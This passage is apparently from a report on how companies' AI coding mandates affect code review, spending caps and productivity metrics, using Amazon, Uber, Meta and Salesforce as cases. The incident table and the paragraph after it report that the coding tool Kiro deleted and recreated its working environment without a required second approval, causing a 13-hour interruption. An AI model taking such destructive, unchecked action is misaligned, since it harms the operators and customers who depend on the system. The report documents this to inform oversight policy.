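These figures suggest that code from agents can get less independent review even without an order from management. But Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found that the share of agents' merged pull requests with no human review later fell in their sample of public projects. It went from more than half in mid-2025 to close to the norm for human work, about 14%, by early 2026. Over roughly the same months, human review coverage at the company told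 to double its output was well below its starting level.

The order may not explain the difference, because the open-source result depends heavily on who counts as a reviewer. For 40.1% of the agents' pull requests, the only person who checked the work was the developer who had assigned it to the agent. Agents' work gets more independent review than human work if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, but less if she counts as the author. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues warn about this and cite another study in which individual reviewers became less watchful over time. Awan found that review grew more permissive even in repositories without agents, which also suggests that something besides orders, and perhaps besides agents, is weakening it.

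There is good evidence that useful tools can increase the volume of code even when companies don't order their use, and fair evidence that agents' code can go without independent review in the same circumstances. The evidence on whether an order reduces review further is much weaker.

### A comparison that could separate the two

A company could find out by giving all its teams the same tools, models and budgets, then randomly assigning half of them an output target. If human review coverage starts at 90% in both groups and a year later is 80% in the teams without a target and 70% in the teams with one, the target accounts for the extra ten-point drop. If coverage is 80% in both groups, the target had no effect on it.

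The first ten points would include both the effect of the tools and the effect of everything else that changed that year. Separating the two would require a third group without AI, which few companies would now accept. Heilman and colleagues rejected such an experiment at Microsoft because taking away an established tool would disrupt people's work and lead them to use other assistants.

Each team would have to review only its own code. Otherwise the teams with a target would send their extra pull requests to reviewers in the other group, and review would get worse in both. The company would have to keep the rules for automatic approval the same everywhere, or record each team's decision to change them as one of the results. It should also count substantive reviews and later failures as well as coverage, since a team can keep coverage at 90% by approving everything after a glance.

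An order to use AI may affect code review differently from an order to produce more, so a careful company would test them separately. If employees meet an AI-usage quota by asking the AI idle questions, the quota might add nothing to the review queue, whereas a target for merged pull requests adds to it directly.

Without an experiment, the next best evidence would come from comparing companies, or branches of one company, that introduced the same kind of order at different times. He and colleagues call for comparisons across firms and staggered rollouts, though mainly to separate the effects of experience with AI from those of improvements in the models. The medical-device company's branches cut their quota in different months, which allowed such a comparison, but nobody has published one for code review.

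### Amazon's outages and the sign-off rule

Management can also restore human checks on code. In March 2026, after Amazon's shopping site and app failed for nearly six hours, the company called engineers to a meeting about a series of outages. The Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* quoted a briefing note that described a "trend of incidents" in recent months and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. The newspaper reported that Dave Treadwell, the senior vice-president who ran the meeting, added in the note that junior and mid-level engineers needed a more senior engineer to sign off any AI-assisted change.

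Amazon disputed much of this in a blog post. It said only one of the recent incidents had involved AI tools, and none had involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon blamed its own systems for letting one user's error spread so far. It also said reports of new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools were false.

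Amazon was answering for outages over about a week, while the note described a pattern going back months and didn't identify the incidents. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, writes that the Financial Times saw two versions of the document and that the reference to AI had disappeared before the meeting. Someone may have removed it because it was wrong or because it was embarrassing.

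The table summarizes reports on three incidents. The March figures come from NDTV, which followed a Business Insider report on internal documents.

| Incident | Damage | AI's reported role | Human check |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025, Amazon's cloud business | 13-hour interruption to a cost calculator | The coding tool Kiro deleted and recreated the environment it was working in | No second person had to approve the change |
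| 2 March 2026, shopping site | About 120,000 lost orders | The AI assistant Q was partly responsible | Not reported |
| 5 March 2026, shopping site | 6.3 million lost orders | None reported | The change skipped a formal documentation and approval process |

None of this shows that AI-written code caused the outages on the shopping site. AI's role in the December incident is clearer, but Amazon blamed misconfigured access and said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool. In Futurism's *Internal Saboteur*, employees say that the company gave its AI tools the same permissions as their operators, and that it normally required a second approval, which was skipped. In both the December incident and the far larger one on 5 March, a change went through without a check that might have stopped it.

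It is also unclear whether the sign-off rule took effect as the Financial Times described it. The documents behind NDTV's account describe a broader measure, a 90-day "code safety reset" for about 335 systems whose failure could directly affect customers. Engineers had to document each change to these systems and have two people review it beforehand. Treadwell called this "controlled friction". If the rule covered every change to those systems, whether or not the engineer had used AI, Amazon could have added human review and still deny singling out people who use AI. For the December incident, the added review is not in doubt, because Amazon itself announced "mandatory peer review for production access" among its new safeguards.

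No report shows that Amazon's push for its developers to use AI led anyone to skip a review. Job cuts may have contributed to the company's wider problems. Several engineers told the Financial Times that their units were dealing with more urgent incidents each day because of the cuts, which eliminated another 16,000 corporate jobs in January. Amazon disputes that the cuts caused more outages.

A restored check still has to fit into the time reviewers have. Suppose 5 of the 15 reviewers in the earlier example are senior, and 270 of the 300 weekly pull requests involve AI. If all 270 need a senior engineer's approval, the five can spend less than six minutes on each, even if they review nothing else. Many sign-offs would then probably become silent approvals. Requiring two reviewers only for the most important systems uses reviewers' time better, provided the company accepts that those systems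 will change more slowly.

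## How companies have changed their usage rules

Anthropic has moved from a flat fee to charging by use, according to *Uber burned through its entire 2026 AI budget in four months* (Angelo, 2026). Under a flat fee, an engineer who leaves an agent running all night costs her employer nothing extra. When the employer pays per token, telling staff to use more AI raises its bill, even if the extra use helps nobody.

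Rogelberg (2026) writes in *Cognition CEO says tech companies got ‘carried away’ with token leaderboards* that companies' AI spending has risen even though tokens have become 90% cheaper since 2023. If the price falls by 90% and use grows twentyfold, the bill doubles. In the most extreme case, an unnamed company accidentally spent $500 million on Claude in one month because it hadn't limited its employees' use, according to an Axios report cited by Osmonbekov (2026) in *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing and tells engineers to use their judgment*.

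### Uber's budget and cap

Uber encouraged AI use with an internal leaderboard that ranked teams by how much they used the tools. It then spent its whole 2026 budget for AI coding tools in four months. In May 2026 Angelo reported that Uber's chief operating officer, Andrew Macdonald, couldn't connect the growing use of Claude Code with more useful features for customers. "That link is not there yet," Macdonald said. He allowed that Uber might be shipping more, but he couldn't measure a benefit.

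The leaderboard may have contributed less to Uber's overspending than it seems. Willison (2026) points out in *Uber Caps Usage of AI Tools Like Claude Code to Manage Costs* that Uber would have set the budget in 2025, before anyone could have predicted how popular coding agents would become. Its teams could have exceeded that budget through useful work alone.

Uber now limits each employee to $1,500 a month in token spending on each AI coding tool. Bloomberg's *Uber Caps Usage of AI Tools Like Claude Code to Manage Costs* (2026) reported on 2 June that Uber had introduced the cap in recent months. The cap applies only to coding agents such as Cursor and Claude Code, and an engineer who uses both can spend $3,000 a month.

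Uber's monthly cap on each tool is generous. The company told to double its output spent an average of $856 per developer on Claude Code in April 2026. Jensen Huang's $250,000 a year is nearly $21,000 a month, and an Uber engineer would have to reach the cap on 14 different tools to spend that much. The cap limits spending by the heaviest users and by agents that run out of control, but it doesn't stop an engineer from wasting $200 a month.

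### Meta's spending limits

On 9 June 2026 Meta told about 6,000 employees that it would limit their token use. An internal platform will track use and spending in real time, set budgets and send alerts about unusual spikes, according to Bloomberg's *Meta Plans to Crack Down on Employee Token Use* (2026), which summarises a report by The Information. That report, *Tokenminimizing* (Mann, 2026), notes that Meta had been pushing staff to adopt AI tools only weeks earlier.

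Meta expected its internal AI use to cost billions of dollars in 2026, according to The Decoder's *Meta shifts from "tokenmaxxing" to token managing*. Meta has about 85,000 employees, so each billion comes to roughly $12,000 per person. Starting in 2027, the company plans to manage tokens through budgets and allocations.

The platform will also steer employees from outside tools such as Claude toward Meta's own MetaCode, according to Shopifreaks' *Meta reverses its AI push, capping employee token usage* (2026). In May, Microsoft reportedly began cancelling most of its direct Claude Code licences and moving engineers to its own Copilot CLI. Switching tools can cut a company's bill without anyone using fewer tokens, and both companies have an interest in promoting their own products.

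### A minimum and a cap on the same count

Engineers who face both a minimum and a cap on AI use get conflicting signals about whether using more is good. They can comply with both by staying between them, but neither rule gives them a reason to consider whether the next task is worth the tokens.

In spring 2026, Salesforce had a minimum of $170 a month across two AI tools and a limit of $420 that engineers could override. Suppose the limit were strict, and three engineers had useful work that required spending $60, $300 and $700 a month on the tools. The first would waste $110 to reach the minimum, the second would be unaffected, and the third would have to give up $280 of useful spending. The company would save $170 overall, but only because the $280 cut from useful work exceeds the $110 wasted.

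Shopifreaks calls Meta's limits a reversal because the company had made "AI-driven impact" a core job expectation. The two don't strictly conflict, because an employee can have a large impact with few tokens. But Meta's technology chief had also praised enormous token spending, so employees who had concluded that heavy use was the way to show impact would reasonably see the limits as a reversal.

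### Amazon's memo of 27 October 2026

After Amazon closed its Kirorank leaderboard, its senior engineers revised the company's guidelines for software developers. In the accompanying memo, which Terkowitz published on 27 October 2026, they urge developers to start using AI daily as soon as possible. They want to judge developers by their effect on customers, the business and their teams. They don't define good AI practice because they expect any definition to look outdated within a year.

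The engineers have a good reason not to rely on results alone, because results can take a long time to appear and are hard to separate from other trends. Suppose a team spends the spring rebuilding the software that estimates delivery times. If fewer parcels arrive late in December, the cause could be the software, mild weather or extra drivers. A manager deciding in May which teams need help can't wait for that evidence.

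Amazon has sometimes used token counts, adoption rates, and the number of code changes and reviews as metrics. The senior engineers call these metrics "deeply flawed" because they are disconnected from what matters, and warn that using them as targets could raise costs and make software more complex. But they also write that the metrics "correlate well with the outputs that matter" and expect this to continue for some time.

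A count of AI use may be a good guide to which teams deliver more and still be a bad thing to reward. In a hypothetical company with 100 teams, half build new services that suit AI agents and half maintain old systems that don't. In the first group, 90% of developers use AI each week and each team delivers 12 features a month. In the second, 50% use it and each team delivers six. Use and delivery correlate strongly, but if the second group reaches 90% by sending idle prompts, its teams will still deliver six features each, and managers will no longer be able to tell from the adoption rate which teams deliver more.

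A correlation between AI use and output gives managers a reason to ask why a team rarely uses AI, but it doesn't establish that the team would deliver more if managers made it use AI more. EconoTimes' *Amazon Reorients AI Metrics Around Customer and Business Outcomes* (2026) notes that Amazon's memo contains no figures for the gains of the teams that have embraced AI most. Token use and commits were only weakly linked at JetBrains, but Amazon looks at other outputs, so its correlation may be stronger.

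Part of Amazon's explanation is also circular. *Amazon admits AI metrics are flawed but says they still count* (Tilo, 2026) quotes the memo's claim that those "not adopting AI or increasing output metrics are falling behind". A team whose output metrics don't rise is falling behind by that definition, no matter how useful its software is to customers.

### The evidence from Amazon's own teams

Amazon has published figures for what it calls "frontier teams", the ones that have embraced AI most. *How frontier teams are reinventing AI-native development*, by Swami Sivasubramanian, a vice-president at Amazon's cloud business, describes a study of more than 50 ordinary teams in the Stores division. It reports a median gain of 4.5 times in features deployed per sprint (a short, fixed period of work), compared with the teams' own past rate.

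That median of 4.5 times covers only the half of the teams that gained the most, according to a talk by Liguori, a senior engineer at the same business (*From AI-Assisted to AI-Native*, 2026). The other half gained less than threefold, so only about a quarter of all the teams reached 4.5 times.

In Liguori's account, the slower half of the teams also used AI, but they added assistants to their existing routines, while the faster half reorganised their work. The faster teams wrote down what agents needed to know about their code, settled the requirements before an agent started, and gave agents tests to run by themselves. A count of weekly users would include both halves as adopters and miss what seems to have separated them. The study can't prove that these habits caused the gains, since well-run teams may be more likely both to reorganise and to deliver quickly.

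Almost every team that Amazon interviewed got slower at first while it changed its habits. A manager who checked output metrics during those weeks could conclude that a team was falling behind, even though it was doing what Amazon recommends. Sivasubramanian advises companies to start with a small pilot instead of a broad rollout. Liguori warned against immediately imposing a mandate on a whole organisation, because teams would have to change before they had learned which practices suited them.

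### Whether an engineer can safely report that AI didn't help

The memo's most unusual instruction is that engineers whose work doesn't benefit from current AI tools should document the reasons, share them with colleagues, bring them to their managers and work on solutions. The senior engineers call a lack of benefit "a finding, not a failing" and say that explaining where AI doesn't yet help demonstrates the judgement they want.

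They also tell managers to look at employees around the 10th percentile of AI adoption, to learn why they don't use it effectively, and around the 90th, to check that heavy use brings matching gains in delivery. Checking the heaviest users is a good way to find tokenmaxxing. This is a much better use of the numbers than a leaderboard, because managers treat the count as a reason to investigate rather than as a rating.

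But an engineer who uses less AI because she finds it doesn't help may end up in the group that managers are watching. Some engineers will always be in that group, because the lowest tenth of 200 developers is 20 people even if everybody doubles their use. Tilo describes the low group as teams, while Osmonbekov describes it as individual users within a manager's team. A team figure would make one engineer's low use less visible, but it would also give her manager a reason to press her to use AI more.

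The two instructions are compatible if the manager asks an employee why she uses so little AI and accepts her reasons, but the memo doesn't require the manager to accept them. According to Tilo, the memo leaves open whether Amazon uses the metrics in formal performance reviews or promotion decisions. However, the senior engineers call it appropriate to use the metrics "with care and judgement" when thinking about one's career, which seems inconsistent with the idea that low use is harmless.

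Neely (2026), in *A finding, not a failing (Amazon)*, doubts that a person reading the data can tell resistance to the tools from information about them. He expects engineers to keep bad news about the tools private if adoption affects their careers, which would give executives too favourable a picture. An engineer can write a careful explanation and hope that her manager believes it, or she can send a few prompts a day and avoid the conversation, which is easier and probably safer. Amazon could change that by keeping adoption figures out of ratings, or by not counting engineers who have a documented finding.

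### What the new rules measure

Companies have tried or proposed several replacements for raw usage targets. The simplest is a lower target. When the medical-device company lowered its target, the usage that disappeared was mostly padding.

Amazon has adopted a measure called normalised deployments, but accounts of it differ. Tilo writes that it tracks engineers who regularly use AI to write useful code. The Miami Herald's *Amazon joins Microsoft in sending AI message to employees* describes it as AI-assisted code that ships. Under either description, an engineer who ships good code without AI gets no credit, so the measure still rewards usage. The "normalized deployment velocity" in Sivasubramanian's study is closer to an outcome metric, because it counts deployed features whether or not AI helped. A team that goes from deploying four features per sprint to 18 scores 4.5, but it could score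 9 by splitting each of the 18 features in two.

A company can also divide its total costs by the number of features it delivers, as Herbold recommends. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, has tried something similar. A write-up on DEV Community, a site for programmers, describes a framework that counts normalised deployments and balances speed against "tension metrics" such as the number of high-severity tickets (reports of serious problems). AWS credits this way of measuring costs with reducing them by 15.9% in a year, although measurement alone doesn't lower costs.

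The Google research programme DORA recommends measuring by team, application or use case. Conaway, writing for DORA, calls company-wide totals meaningless and individual scores harmful. He thinks token counts have some value for finding heavy users who could teach others, but he has also heard of developers hiding their best prompts from colleagues to stay ahead on a leaderboard. He suggests combining DORA's usual measures of software delivery with the cost per accepted change and the rework rate, which shows how much code developers have to redo.

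| Rule | What it counts | An easy way to game it | Effect on human review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower quota | Queries per person | Send empty queries up to the new number | No direct effect |
| Uber's cap | Dollars per person and tool | Move to another tool | May limit the volume of code, but also the checks that agents run |
| Normalised deployment velocity | Features deployed, compared with the past | Split features | Rewards faster approval |
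| Cost per delivered feature | Total cost divided by features | Split features or choose easy ones | Makes review look like an expense |
| DORA's advice | A team's delivery, costs and rework | Split changes | May reveal poor review later |

No rule in the table requires a person to read the code. A cost measure gives teams a reason to keep reviewing code only if it includes the damage from failures. Suppose a team delivers 20 features for $100,000, including $10,000 worth of reviewers' time, so each feature costs $5,000. If the team stops reviewing, the cost per feature falls to $4,500 before counting any extra faults. The team saves money unless those faults cost more than $10,000, and some of them may not appear until the next budget year.

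Measuring deployments puts pressure on the people who decide whether code may ship. Liguori gives the example of a product that once took 9 to 12 months to build and now takes one or two. If executives still spend two months deciding whether to build it and two more approving its launch, those decisions take up most of the schedule. She recommends making decisions faster, especially those that are easy to reverse. This is sensible for small changes such as a button's colour, but counting only deployments gives a company no reason to treat payment code differently.

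DORA's combination is the hardest to game, because a team that splits its changes to lower the cost of each must still keep its rework down. But a change counts as accepted whether a colleague read every line or an AI program approved it. A company that wants to keep human review would need a separate target for it, such as the coverage and depth targets that He and colleagues recommend.

Rogelberg reports a simpler proposal from Scott Wu, whose company, Cognition, makes the coding agent Devin. Wu wants companies to rank engineers by how much output they produce instead of how many tokens they use. Unless a company can measure useful output, engineers could climb the new leaderboard by giving their colleagues more code to review.

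### Which companies still set usage targets

Amazon still has a target for AI use. In late October 2026, Tilo still listed Amazon's 80% target for weekly use. Senior engineers had just warned in a memo against turning usage metrics into targets, so Amazon isn't fully following their advice.

Amazon's retail division also aims for 80% of its more than 2,100 engineering teams to adopt "AI-native practices", up from about 60% in February, according to an internal document summarised in Shopifreaks' *Amazon is tracking AI adoption among 2,100+ retail engineering teams* (2026). It expects at least 25 teams to increase their output tenfold this year. The adoption goal is harder to fake than weekly use because a team can't reorganise its work by sending one prompt. However, the tenfold target could produce far more code than reviewers can read.

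Meta moved away from rewarding usage in September, when it removed "usage of AI" from its review guidance. Shopify still tracks spending, but it replaced its leaderboard with a "usage dashboard" to reduce competition and added "circuit breakers" that catch runaway agents. Osmonbekov reports that Shopify's chief executive, Tobi Lütke, has since complained about "slop grenades", AI-generated emails and code that leave colleagues with more to review. She doesn't report that he withdrew his expectation that everyone use AI.

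Salesforce's monthly minimum was reported in April 2026, and the demands at Xiaomi and 58.com in June, so any of them may have changed since. The Washington Post reported in November that some employers still require a set number of tokens.
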